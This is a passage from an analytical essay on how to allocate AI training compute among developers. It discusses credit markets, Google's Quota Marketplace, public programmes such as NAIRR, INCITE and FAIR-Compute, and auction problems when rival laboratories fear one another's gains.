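Sivan and colleagues show that letting the price of compute rise and fall avoids these problems in their model. In the first example with two teams, the planner gives each team two credits and sets the price in each round so that demand equals supply. If both teams expect a price of one credit per block, team 1 spends both its credits in the first round and team 2 spends both in the second. Each team gets two blocks worth 1 apiece.

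The market's allocation is provably Pareto optimal, however much prices vary. Suppose another allocation were better for one team and no worse for any other. The team that prefers it must be unable to afford its share, or it would have bought it. Every other team's share must cost at least as much as what that team bought, or the team would have bought it and spent the leftover credits on more compute. The alternative must therefore cost more in total than the actual allocation. This is impossible, because both contain the same number of blocks in each round at the same prices.

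The market is also roughly fair. A developer that spends at most 25% more credits per unit of compute than the market average gets at least 1/1.25, or 80%, of its fair share. The developers that get the least compute for their credits are those that need it at the same time as everyone else.

These results assume that developers can predict their own needs and future prices, and that total requests always meet or exceed the supply. They also assume that no participant can move the price alone, which is false with two teams. Suppose ε is 0.1 and team 2 saves all its credits for the second round, as before. Team 1 then has no competition in the first round, so it can bid 0.01 credits and still get both blocks. With its remaining 1.99 credits, it buys about half of the second round. Team 1's total rises from 2 to about 2.1, while team 2's falls from 2 to about 1. Team 2 would try to prevent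 this by also bidding in the first round, and the trade would break down. A compute pool with three or four laboratories would be closer to this case than to the market in the theorem.

### A market for donated food

Real organisations have used credits successfully. Feeding America, a charity, distributes donated food to more than 200 independent food banks across the United States. Until 2005, it offered them food in turn. It then introduced auctions in which food banks bid for truckloads with an artificial currency called shares. It issues shares according to need, measured largely by how many poor people each food bank serves. Every night, it redistributes the shares spent that day among all the food banks by the same measure.

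Canice Prendergast, an economist who helped design the system, estimates in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022) that the change increased the value of the food by 21%, or about $115 million a year. Food banks chose very different food from what they had received before. Small food banks obtained 72% more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss in nutrition. Donors also gave over 100 million pounds more food.

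The food banks' experience is strong evidence that independent organisations can understand a credit market and benefit from it, although Prendergast had to infer the value of the food from their bids, and donations might have risen for other reasons. But the conditions were favourable. With over 200 bidders and new loads every day, a single food bank seldom had much influence on prices, and charities with a common purpose have little reason to want one another to go short.

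### How credit schemes go wrong

If developers can save credits, one of them might spend none for two years and then outbid everyone for months. This may be a sensible way to prepare for a large training run, but it can also lock rivals out at a critical moment. The planner could limit this by capping bids or making credits expire.

Making credits expire loses much of their benefit. *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026) studies credits that cannot be saved or transferred, which buyers divide among different items. That would suit a planner with several types of chip to allocate at once, but it prevents teams from giving up compute in one month to get more in another. If the two teams in the earlier example had one credit per round and couldn't save it, each would spend its credit every time, so they would split every round equally and be back at 1 + ε.

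Saved credits cause a different problem when the programme ends. Credits have no use after the last month, so in that month every developer bids its whole balance and the block goes to whoever has the most left, regardless of need. Developers who foresee this will start spending earlier. *To Spend or to Gain* (2024) notes that most recent theory covers schemes like this, in which developers receive credits once and the number of rounds is finite.

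Returning spent credits to the participants, as the food banks' market does, keeps the credits in circulation but also refunds part of each bidder's own spending. A developer with a one-third share of the returned credits gets back 3 of every 9 it spends, so it gives up only 6. The refund is tiny for a typical food bank, which is one of 200.

Credits also move some of the dispute from the auction to earlier negotiations, where developers will fight over their initial shares. The theory takes fair shares as given, and they largely determine how much compute each developer can get. Feeding America could count poor people, but the planner has no comparable measure of how much compute a laboratory deserves. If the planner bases shares on past use, developers have a reason to run wasteful jobs before the scheme begins, and if it uses forecasts of need, they have a reason to exaggerate.

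A developer might also bid for compute it doesn't intend to use. Sivan and colleagues describe how a participant could submit a job that is almost impossible to run. If the planner charges only for jobs that run, that participant pays nothing, while its bid raises the price for everyone else. Charging for all awarded compute, used or not, would discourage this, but developers would then also pay when the planner's own systems failed to run their jobs.

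Resale for cash undermines the scheme, because its guarantees depend on credits having no value outside it. Suppose a block is worth 3 to a public programme's research, and a rich laboratory would pay 9 for it. If the programme can sell its credits or computing time, it will bid as if the block were worth 9. Resale might put the block to more valuable use, but cash would again decide who trains, and the public subsidy would go to whoever was quickest to resell.

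## Compute allocation in practice at Google and in public programmes

Google already allocates training chips with credits. Its Quota Marketplace covers several hundred thousand chips, a double-digit percentage of those the company uses for machine learning, and several thousand people use it every day. In July 2026, Sivan and colleagues, who proved the theorems in favour of moving prices, described how Google built the marketplace and what it achieved. Public programmes have far fewer chips and mostly choose among written applications.

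Under Google's older system, which still governs many of its chips, each business unit has a fixed pool of chips. Managers review needs every quarter or half-year, and the allocation hardly changes between reviews. Sivan and colleagues doubt that anyone can predict needs so far ahead. Managers know the company's goals but not how urgent a particular job is. Engineers, who know their own jobs, can't tell how those jobs compare with everyone else's.

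### How credits become chips

The marketplace works in six steps.

1. Company managers give each business unit a market weight, which sets its purchasing power relative to other units.
2. Managers within the unit give each team an income in credits.
3. Engineers submit jobs as they always did, and each team ranks its jobs in a queue.
4. An automated bidder works down the queue, estimates what each job will cost, and turns the team's balance, income and settings into one bid for each type of chip.
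5. About once a minute, the marketplace calculates a price for each type of chip at which demand equals supply. Each team gets all the chips it asked for, or as many as its bid can buy if that is fewer.
6. Every five minutes, a separate process pays out income and charges teams for the chips they occupied.

Suppose 100 chips of one type are available. Team 1 wants 80 and bids 120 credits in total, team 2 wants 80 and bids 60, and team 3 wants 10 and bids 60. At a price of 2 credits per chip, team 1 can afford 60 chips and team 2 can afford 30. Team 3 gets the 10 it wants and pays 20 of the 60 credits it bid. If another 50 chips become available, the price falls to 1 credit and the allocation changes without negotiation: team 1 gets the 80 chips it wants and team 2 gets 60.

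This pricing rule is not truthful. If team 1 bids 90 instead of 120 for the original 100 chips, the price drops to about 1.67 and the team still gets 54 chips. It saves a quarter of its credits and loses only a tenth of its chips. Three or four laboratories would have the same reason to bid low. Sivan and colleagues mention VCG payments as a possible defence against another kind of manipulation, but they worry that users would find it hard to understand a system in which every job has its own price.

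Each business unit issues its own credits, and its market weight determines their total value. If a unit with a weight of 60 issues 600 credits an hour, each is worth 0.1. If it issues 1,200, each is worth 0.05, so it cannot gain purchasing power by issuing more. Some units also own chips from before the market existed, which makes compute cheaper for their teams. A unit that owns 50 chips and buys another 50 at 2 credits each charges its teams 1 credit for each of the 100.

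Engineers can set the most they will pay for a job, and a dashboard shows them current and past prices for every chip type. They can then wait or switch to a cheaper chip. Most rely on the default settings except when prices swing widely.

### Steady bids and a fallback

The marketplace accepts a bid only if the team could keep spending at that rate for the next 120 minutes. A team with 240 credits and no income, for example, can spend at most 2 credits a minute. Without this rule, a team could outbid everyone for a few minutes and then run out of credits, which would stop its own job and disrupt others. The rule also stops bids from jumping whenever the system updates team accounts.

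Two hours is long enough to steady a market that recalculates prices every minute, but a laboratory that had saved credits for two years could easily pass the test. To guard against this, Google also limits a team's bid to a multiple of its income. If the multiple is 4, a team that earns 5 credits a minute can bid no more than 20 a minute, however much it has saved.

The whole market runs as a single program, so a fault could affect jobs across the company. To limit the damage, Google separated the market, which only supplies quotas, from the scheduler, which starts and stops jobs. If the market fails, the scheduler keeps using the last valid quotas. The chips keep running and in effect return to fixed pools, though the quotas gradually become out of date. Google also stores the inputs and results of every market round, so engineers can replay past rounds to investigate faults or test new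 rules. Such a record would help a planner that had to justify its awards to suspicious rivals.

### What Google measured

Sivan and colleagues compare the use of the same popular chip type in two pools of similar size, each with hundreds of thousands of chips. One pool uses the marketplace and the other uses fixed quotas. On average, jobs occupied 93% of the chips in the marketplace pool and 75% in the fixed-quota pool. Opportunistic jobs, which run on spare chips without any quota, occupied 5.67% of the marketplace pool and 33.5% of the fixed-quota pool. Jobs with a quota therefore occupied about 87% of the marketplace pool and 42% of the fixed-quota pool.

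Google did not assign teams or jobs to the pools at random, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of work in each. The fall in opportunistic use is also partly a matter of definition, because the marketplace issues new quotas every minute to match current demand, so nearly every job that runs will have one. Those quotas do reflect the company's priorities, which is an improvement on giving spare chips to whoever asks. But an occupied chip is not necessarily doing useful work, and Sivan and colleagues do not estimate how much more valuable the resulting research was. The 18-point gap in occupancy is the stronger result, and it is large enough that the market probably caused much of it.

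The market also brought idle chips into use. Google keeps a reserve of chips for surges in customer traffic, and new chips often arrive days or weeks before the unit that ordered them is due to receive them. Managers could not easily lend these chips when taking them back was slow, but the market can return them within minutes. Over ten weeks, these chips raised the market's capacity by at least about 25%.

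Engineers responded to prices without instructions from managers. When Google added a new type of chip, it was cheap at first because using it meant adapting existing software. Teams noticed the low price, told one another about it and moved their work. The price soon rose almost to that of the older type. In the conventional pool, occupancy of the same new chips lagged well behind supply.

### Chips in the wrong place or the wrong shape

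The marketplace interrupts jobs somewhat more often than fixed quotas do, because a team can lose chips when prices rise. Most training jobs can resume from a saved copy of the model, but every interruption delays them.

The quota sold in the market entitles a team to chips of a certain type somewhere in Google's data centres, but some jobs need chips in a particular location. In about 10% of cases, teams have enough quota but face competition for chips where they need them. Google decided against running a separate market in each location because small markets had erratic prices and left more chips idle.

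In about 1% of cases, a location has enough free chips but they do not form the right block. A 64-chip job, for example, may need a four-by-four-by-four cube of directly linked chips. The scheduler then has to interrupt other jobs to assemble the block. Google accepted this because pricing every possible shape would make the market much more complicated. The figure would probably be far higher for frontier training, where a single run may need tens of thousands of connected chips.

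### Why it works inside one company

The teams all work for Google. Sivan and colleagues say that everyone agrees on the aim of maximising value to Google, and that senior managers settle disagreements about what is most valuable. The managers express their decisions as market weights and credit incomes. Rival laboratories have no common superior, so a planner would first have to get them to accept its weights.

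Sivan and colleagues also present credits as easier to adjust than chips because a manager can give one team more credits without taking any from another. But the extra credits still reduce the share of chips that other teams can buy. If two teams with equal incomes compete for the same chips, doubling one team's income raises its share from a half to two thirds and cuts the other's to a third. Inside Google, the loss is spread over many teams as a small rise in prices, so few are likely to protest. A laboratory, however, would notice immediately if a planner doubled its main rival's credits.

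Google also monitors its teams' job queues, counts the chips each job occupies and charges accordingly, so a team cannot hide its consumption. Laboratories would be reluctant to give a planner this access, because a queue of training jobs reveals a good deal about what a developer intends to release.

Google relies on a company policy against deliberately disrupting other teams to deal with some known weaknesses. One is that a business unit can raise the value of its teams' saved credits by issuing fewer new ones. Suppose a unit with a weight of 100 issues 1,000 credits an hour, so each is worth 0.1, and its teams save 5,000 credits, worth 500 in total. If the unit then issues only 100 an hour, each new credit is worth 1, and if old credits count the same as new ones, the savings are worth 5,000. Google could mark every credit with its original value or shrink the teams' balances, but either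 would confuse or anger users. A planner for rival developers could avoid this problem by issuing all the credits itself.

Rivals could meet one of the conditions quite easily. Google's business units pay for their market weight out of real budgets that they could have spent on staff or equipment, so they have a reason not to ask for more purchasing power than they need. Governments that paid into a shared pool would have the same reason.

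### Applying to the NAIRR

The main American programme for academic AI research is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF). It began as a pilot in 2024 and, by NSF's count, has supported over 800 research projects. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026).

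Applicants for a full NAIRR Pilot award write a proposal of up to three pages. Dahan (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, explains that at least two reviewers assess each proposal, in rounds held about once a month. The reviewers consider how well the project fits NAIRR's priorities, whether the team is ready to start, and whether it has justified its estimate of the compute it needs. A committee with a representative from every provider then matches successful projects to machines and may change the amount of compute awarded. Applicants hear within three months and must use their award within twelve. Smaller start-up projects get an answer in two weeks.

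NAIRR has no prices, so it relies on reviewers to catch exaggerated requests. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) gives examples of good and bad estimates of compute needs. In one bad example, the applicants ask for 18,000 hours on computers with four GPUs each, or 72,000 GPU-hours. They cite earlier experiments that took between about 500 and 2,000 GPU-hours but don't explain how they got from those figures to the total. In a good example, the applicants request 50,000 GPU-hours for about 200 training runs, plus time on another type of chip. They list the number of runs for each task and cite a measured time for one run.

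In this kind of review, reviewers can detect poor arithmetic, but they cannot tell whether the applicants need 200 runs or could manage with 50. The process also favours teams that have done similar work, because they have measurements to cite. The start-up awards partly make up for this by letting newcomers run tests before they submit a full application. In frontier training, where each generation of models may be much larger than the last, even an experienced laboratory might have no comparable run to show reviewers.

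### Energy Department supercomputers

The US Department of Energy has much larger machines. Its INCITE programme plans to award up to 60% of the available time on two of them, Frontier and Aurora, for 2027. INCITE expects most awards to be between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours, according to its *Call for Proposals*. A node is one of the machine's thousands of linked computers, each with several accelerator chips. Experts review the science and the team's ability to use the machines, and potential scientific impact matters most, according to INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*. One team received 470,000 node-hours on Frontier in 2026 to study the gas between galaxies (INCITE, 2026).

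A second programme, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), favours work related to the department's mission and risky projects that could bring large benefits. It limits the size of requests and directs very large ones to INCITE. Applicants can now request up to three years of computing time but must submit a renewal proposal for each year after the first, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025).

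In 2026, ALCC also introduced a penalty for unused time. According to DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*, a project that had used less than 10% of its award by 1 November would lose 25% of the remainder, and one that had used between 10% and 25% would lose 15% of the remainder. The programme cuts allocations again in March and gives the recovered time to other projects.

The rule discourages hoarding, but the sharp threshold creates an incentive to waste compute. Suppose a project has an award of 1 million node-hours and has used 90,000 by the end of October. It would lose 227,500 and have 682,500 left. If it quickly ran 20,000 node-hours of useless jobs, it would pass the 10% threshold, lose only 133,500 and have 756,500 left, which is 74,000 more. A penalty that rose gradually with unused time would remove this jump. Letting projects save credits would allow them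 to wait until they had something worth running, although saving causes other problems.

The department's newest effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump established in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, reports that officials had chosen its first 278 projects by July 2026, when they announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments. GovCIO Media & Research's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* explains that the first funding round also gives access to the American Science Cloud, a shared platform that connects the department's computers, data and AI models. Here too, officials choose among competing proposals, and the winners receive compute as part of the award.

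### Credits and queues in Britain

British facilities combine peer review with automatic scheduling. *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) examines how they allocate compute and how users respond. Between February and June 2026, the team interviewed staff at seven organisations, including facility operators, the national research funder, and the government department behind the AI Research Resource, Britain's public compute programme for AI. Their survey drew only ten responses, mostly from people who run facilities or support users. The interviews are therefore the better evidence, especially where organisations with different interests gave the same account.

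DiRAC, a service for physicists and astronomers, comes closest to the credit schemes in the theory. It awards credits for processor time through peer review, in which reviewers judge the science and the computing plan separately. Each round brings about 67 applications. The credits expire every quarter, and DiRAC follows up if a small project uses less than 50% of its award or a large one less than 80%. JASMIN, which serves environmental science, manages processor time more lightly because storage is its scarcer resource. Zachariadis and colleagues conclude that such differences are reasonable responses to different shortages.

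Operators told them that a review can take 60 to 100 hours of staff time and that decisions may come months after a call opens. The team regards this human review, rather than hardware, as the main obstacle to expanding access. For frontier compute, however, a planner with four applicants and billions of dollars at stake could reasonably spend thousands of staff hours on each request. Slow decisions would be a greater problem than the staff time needed for review.

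EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing programme, also invites applications. Its federation platform gives researchers one login for several machines and a shared system for managing their allocations. ACCESS, an American programme, goes further by giving researchers credits they can move between machines. It sets exchange rates by comparing how fast the machines run standard tests. A planner with several generations of chips would need similar rates, because an hour on a new chip may be worth several on an old one.

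Once a project has its allocation, its jobs usually still have to queue. Slurm, a widely used scheduling program, gives every waiting job a score based on how long it has waited, how large it is, its service tier and how much computing time its owner has used recently. Administrators choose the weight of each factor. The job with the highest score starts first, and smaller jobs fill the gaps if they will not delay it. The part of the score that depends on past use, called fair share, falls when a user runs many jobs and recovers with time, much like the balances in the promised-utility mechanism. However, administrators do not calculate these changes to make honest requests a user's best choice.

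British facilities have no common record of requests, use and reasons for refusal, so it is hard to judge how often the programmes turn away good projects. The trend is clearer in the United States, where the National Academies' *Future Directions for NSF’s Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* finds that the number of users and the cost of hardware are growing faster than public investment.

### Padded requests

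Users of these queues have to say in advance how long each job will run. Many systems stop a job that exceeds its limit, which can destroy days of work, so users ask for more time than they expect to need. The survey respondents reported that users consistently overestimate. Overestimating usually makes a job wait longer, because a longer request is harder to fit into a gap in the schedule. Users overestimate partly because they are unsure how long a job will take, so a planner that treated every overestimate as a lie would punish honest users.

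Zachariadis and colleagues wanted to test scheduling rules on British job records, but no facility could release them on workable terms in time, so they used records from Anvil, a university supercomputer in Indiana. Anvil was only about 25% busy in the period they studied, and every rule gave similar results. They therefore generated busier artificial workloads with the same kinds of jobs. On one of these, the average wait was 113 minutes under first come, first served. A simple rule based on job size cut it to 81 minutes, about the same as a schedule made with full knowledge of all the jobs. They recommend adjusting existing schedulers before replacing them, which seems sensible for ordinary research computing.

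In another test, the researchers shortened 20% of the jobs, and the average wait fell from 222 to 195 minutes. The shorter run times also changed the order of the queue, so some unchanged jobs waited longer. If the order had stayed the same, the average would have fallen to 173 minutes. These results show that one user's run times affect how long other users wait. They do not show how much users gain by misreporting run times, because the researchers did not simulate users who pad requests on purpose.

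A schedule can keep a machine busy and still lose much of the value of its jobs. In one simulation, 500 jobs were given deadlines and scientific values. A schedule calculated with full knowledge finished every job on time and achieved all 2,388 units of value. Three practical rules kept the machine busier and cut the average wait by about half, but they finished only about 340 jobs on time and achieved between 1,552 and 1,612 units.

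Zachariadis and colleagues use this result to argue for schedulers that take value into account, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. One of the three practical rules already gave priority to valuable jobs, and it finished 339 jobs on time, compared with 341 for first come, first served. Much of the loss may therefore come from not knowing which jobs will arrive later, which better reports of value would not fix.

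A final set of simulations linked two computer systems, one mostly idle and one busy. Sending each job wherever it seemed likely to finish first cut the average wait from 128 minutes to 4, but also sent almost 6,000 jobs from the idle system to the busy one. When the researchers allowed a move only if it saved enough time and the receiving system had room, fewer than 1,800 jobs moved that way, and the average wait was 9 minutes. They suspect that unrestricted transfers would harm the busy system's own users but did not measure this. Governments that pooled their chips would probably insist on such a limit, since each would want to protect its own users.

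### Measure first

FAIR-Compute makes eight recommendations for Britain's national computing service. The two most urgent are that facilities should record in a common format what each job requested and used, at an estimated initial cost of £140,000, and that they should report how much of the reserved compute did useful work. At present, facilities mostly charge for reserved capacity, so a job that leaves its processors idle is charged as much as one that keeps them busy.

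The next group of measures would make the current system fairer and faster. It includes guidance on setting scheduler weights, a quick route for small requests, exchange rates between machines, and checks that compare requests with actual use. Users who repeatedly ask for too much would lose some priority, but the penalties would be gradual and users could appeal. These penalties are much milder than the permanent exclusion in the audit mechanism of Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, and a public body would be far more likely to enforce them, but the planner has to check more often when penalties are milder.

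Only the last two recommendations resemble the mechanisms in the theory. One would pilot giving jobs priority according to how much value they lose by waiting, and the other would set rules or tolls for moving jobs between systems. Zachariadis and colleagues expect users to exaggerate their urgency if doing so earns them priority, so they want to test the priority scheme under both honest and strategic reporting before anyone relies on it. They put both recommendations at the bottom of their list, partly because facilities do not yet collect the data that either would need.

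### How close public pools come to frontier scale

The table compares some of these resources with the clusters that laboratories rent on long contracts. The chips differ in speed, so the comparison is rough. The INCITE figure assumes four accelerators per node on Frontier and six on Aurora.

| Resource | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| The good NAIRR example, 50,000 GPU-hours | 6 chips for a year |
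| A private donation to NAIRR of 1 million H100-hours | 114 chips for a year |
| NAIRR's largest federally supported system of H100-class chips | 608 chips |
| An INCITE award of 2 million node-hours | 900 to 1,400 chips for a year |
| A laboratory's 100-megawatt cluster | 48,000 chips |
| Google's Quota Marketplace | several hundred thousand chips |

NAIRR does not serve frontier training. The cloud company Voltage Park made the donation in the table, as NSF announced. A 48,000-chip cluster would supply the same number of chip-hours in about 21 hours. Typical projects train specialised models, for example to identify crop pests or help plan cancer treatment, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. Researchers must make their results openly available, which few frontier developers would accept for their best models.

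The British facilities in FAIR-Compute mainly serve academic research. The government's AI Research Resource is closer in purpose, but officials there told the researchers that they were still working out how to define and measure productive use. Europe's planned gigafactories, if built, might eventually be large enough for frontier training.

The Genesis Mission is the most likely of the American programmes to reach that scale. The order that created it, as quoted by Lockwood, calls for computers capable of "large-scale model training", although the stated aim is to build models for science. The department is also obtaining hardware in new ways. Oak Ridge National Laboratory leases its Lux supercomputer instead of buying it, under a joint investment with the chip maker AMD, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model*.

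So far, the leading AI laboratories have taken part in the Genesis Mission mainly as suppliers. In October 2026, eleven companies promised it $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits, including $1 billion from NVIDIA and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). Anthropic and Google also contributed. To attract these companies as applicants, a public pool would have to offer them something they could not already get from their own data centres or private contracts.

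## Developers whose gains depend on what their rivals receive

Teams at Google compete for chips but have little reason to want each other's projects to fail. A laboratory racing to release the best model, by contrast, may lose customers, staff and investors when a rival obtains a large cluster. Most of the mechanisms described so far, including the IAPD framework of Dai and colleagues, do not account for such losses.

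When one developer's allocation affects someone else, economists call the effect an externality. Externalities between rivals change what developers bid and whether they take part, and make it harder to say which allocation is best.

### What a bid means when losing hurts

Suppose a block of compute is worth $10 million to developer A and $6 million to developer B. If A gets the block, it will train a model that takes B's customers, and B will lose $7 million. A loses nothing if B gets the block.

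In a second-price auction, B's payoff is 6 − p if it wins at price p and −7 if A wins, so B prefers to win at any price below 13. B bids 13 and A bids 10, so B wins and pays 10. B's payoff is −4, which is worse than if there had been no auction but better than the −7 it would get if A won.

B's bid of 13 is honest, because B would gain 6 from using the block and avoid the loss of 7 it would suffer if A got it. But the planner cannot tell how much of the bid reflects B's need for compute and how much reflects its fear of A. If the planner counts only the value of using the block, A should win, because 10 is more than 6. If it also counts B's loss, B should win, because giving the block to A produces a net value of only 10 − 7 = 3.

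*Strategic Nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) proves a general version of this result for two bidders who know each other's values. The bidder with the larger sum of value and feared loss wins and pays at least the other's sum. The paper studies a first-price auction, but the outcome in this example is the same. If losses count, such an auction also selects the better of the two recipients. B's value plus its feared loss exceeds A's sum exactly when B's value minus the harm B does to A exceeds A's value minus the harm A does to B.

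The random offers in IAPD do not suit a developer like B. In an ordinary round, B wants to bid 13 because A will win otherwise. In an exploration round, the block will stay idle if B declines it, so B would pay at most 6. B has to submit one report for both cases, and because exploration is rare, it will report close to 13. B also has a new reason to manipulate the shadow price, since a price that keeps A out is worth 7 a round to B even when B needs no compute.

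How much B would pay to keep compute from A depends on whether A can get it elsewhere. If A can, winning a block of compute in a public pool gives B little protection. Under a legal cap A cannot, so most of B's bid could reflect its fear of A getting the block.

### When everybody would prefer no sale

Suppose that A and B each value the block at 10 and would each lose 15 if the other got it. Both bid 25. The winner pays 25 and ends up at −15, the same as the loser. Both would be at zero if the block stayed idle, but neither can keep it idle by not bidding, because the other would then win.

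*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a similar trap in a model of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. When the market is large enough, the firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

A seller can profit from this kind of fear. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, point out that what a buyer will pay depends on what happens if it refuses to take part, which the seller decides. In the example, the seller could announce that it will keep the block if each developer pays slightly less than 15, but will give the block to the other developer if one refuses. Both would pay, so the seller would collect almost 30 and still have the block, whereas the auction would have brought in 25. More generally, if giving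 the block to any buyer would harm the others by more than the block is worth to that buyer, the seller earns most by selling nothing and charging each buyer to avoid the outcome it fears most.

The title refers to Ukraine, which had 176 intercontinental missiles on its soil after the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia did not need the missiles but feared that they would spread. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons, and in 1994 it received $350 million in American economic aid and another $350 million towards dismantling them. Russia was also thought to have cancelled about $900 million of debt. These events fit the model but do not prove that Ukraine was following such a strategy. Keeping a working arsenal would also have cost more than $5 billion a year, by one estimate.

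The same approach works when buyers have private information. Jehiel and colleagues consider two buyers whose values, and the harm each would do to the other, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The most profitable mechanism sells only if the higher value is above 0.75, compared with 0.5 if there were no harm. It charges every buyer at least 0.375, even one with no chance of winning. The seller earns 1.11 on average, more than the item could be worth to either buyer.

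A public planner would have no good reason to make such threats, since they leave the developers as badly off as if a rival had won. But high revenue from a compute auction could reflect developers' fear of one another, so the planner should not take it as proof that the compute is going to good use.

### Waiting for someone else to pay

Suppose the first example has a third developer, C. Like B, it gains 6 from the block and loses 7 if A gets it. B and C do not harm each other. If B outbids A, B ends up at −4 and C at 0. If C outbids A, their results are swapped. If neither does, both end up at −7. Each would outbid A if it had to, but would much rather the other did.

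Suppose B and C each decide whether to enter the auction without knowing the other's choice, and each is equally likely to buy the block if both enter. In one equilibrium only B enters, and in another only C does. In a third, each enters with probability 0.6. Entering then gives −2 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = −2.8 on average, and staying out gives −7 × 0.4 = −2.8. With probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, neither enters and A gets the block. The total is then 10 − 7 − 7 = −4, the worst possible outcome if losses count.

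Jehiel and Moldovanu find the same problem in a market of three firms, where an invention would reduce the costs of only one of them. Unless the invention is a large improvement, one of the other two buys the patent and leaves it unused, and consumers suffer. A laboratory might buy a month on a cluster just to keep a rival from using it. The laboratory would have to pay again every month, whereas a firm buys a patent only once. A penalty for unused time, like the one at the US Department of Energy, would discourage this somewhat, but the laboratory could avoid the penalty by running jobs of little value.

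Fear of a rival's win can also make an auction's result hard to predict. Suppose all three developers value the block at 5. A and B would each lose 10 if the other won, but only 2 if C won. C would lose 4 if either of them won. If A and B each expect the other to win, they bid the price up to 15, and the winner takes a net loss of 10. If they expect C to win, they stop at 7, C buys the block for slightly more, and A and B lose only 2 each. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the winner and the price depend on who the developers expect to win.

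In the first of these equilibria, A would do better to withdraw publicly. B would no longer fear A, so C would outbid B, and A would lose 2 instead of 10. According to The Economist, as cited by Jehiel and Moldovanu, something similar happened when the French food group BSN fought Italy's Agnelli family for control of the mineral-water company Perrier. BSN proposed that Nestlé, a powerful competitor, take control instead, because BSN feared the Agnellis more. It made its withdrawal credible by selling its Perrier shares to Nestlé.

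### Asking about every outcome

Much of this trouble arises because each developer submits only one number. A planner could instead ask every developer how much it values each possible outcome, including those in which a rival gets the block. The planner would then choose the outcome with the highest total reported value and charge VCG payments as before. Honest reporting is still a dominant strategy if each developer knows its own gains and losses.

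In the example where A threatens both B and C, the total is −4 if A gets the block and 6 if B or C does. If the planner breaks the tie in favour of B, B pays 6, because without B the planner could have achieved 6 by giving the block to C. B and C both end up at zero. B no longer has to pay 10 to protect them both, because C's report now counts against A even though C pays nothing.

If A and B would each gain 10 from receiving the block and lose 15 if the other received it, the planner leaves the block idle. Each developer still pays 10, because its objection deprives the other of a block worth 10. Each ends up 10 worse off, which is better than losing 15, but they might find it hard to accept paying for compute that nobody receives.

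A developer would also have to report many more numbers, since it could value each division of the compute differently. Ten identical blocks can be divided among three developers in 286 ways if some blocks may stay idle. The planner would need a simpler form of report, such as a fixed loss for each block that a particular rival receives, but this might misrepresent what a developer fears. Developers might collude by exaggerating their losses together.

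### Is a rival's loss a cost to society?

A planner could reasonably ignore B's loss of 7. B loses because its customers prefer A's model, and much of what B loses goes to A or to those customers. If the planner counted B's loss against A, an established laboratory could keep out a better competitor because it had a lot to lose.

But a transfer cancels out only if the planner counts both the gain and the loss. If 7 of A's gain of 10 is profit taken from B, the two laboratories together gain only 3. A planner that ignores B's loss counts the 7 taken from B as new value.

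The allocation also affects customers and the public. Suppose A's model gives customers benefits worth 5 more than they pay, but training it exposes the public to a risk valued at 4. B's use of the block has no such effects. The table adds one item at a time.

| What the planner counts | Value if A gets the block | Value if B gets the block |
|---|---|---|
| The winner's own gain | 10 | 6 |
| And B's loss | 3 | 6 |
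| And the gain to customers | 8 | 6 |
| And the risk to the public | 4 | 6 |

Each added item reverses the ranking. The planner should count all four, but neither laboratory's report includes the last two. If the planner cannot estimate those two, counting B's loss tends to protect established laboratories, while ignoring that loss tends to reward laboratories that gain mainly at a rival's expense.

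*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share a risk of catastrophe. When one laboratory loses the prize, another gains it, but a catastrophe destroys what all of them have at stake. Each laboratory considers only its own share of the risk that its speed adds.

In this model, racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the probability would be 4.1%. Removing the contest for the prize first closes over 90% of the gap between the two probabilities. The contest accounts for less of the gap if the shared risk is dealt with first, and its average share over the two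 orders is 65%.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of the contest so that laboratories would race at the assumed speed. The figures therefore illustrate the argument and are not a forecast. If the probability of catastrophe is 25% instead, the contest's average share is 44%. If the model is even roughly right, much of what laboratories would bid for compute reflects a wish to get ahead of one another, which is worth nothing to them as a group.

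Dividing compute among more laboratories to keep the race fair could make it more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed and increases the risk of disaster. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on the size of the market. So even a planner that cared only about safety could not assume that equal shares, or smaller ones, would be best.

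Another option is to reduce the rivalry itself. In Gan's model, if every laboratory immediately published its findings about capabilities, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. A public compute pool could require recipients to publish their findings, much as NAIRR requires open results. In practice, laboratories would publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use what they published.

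### Harm that no report contains

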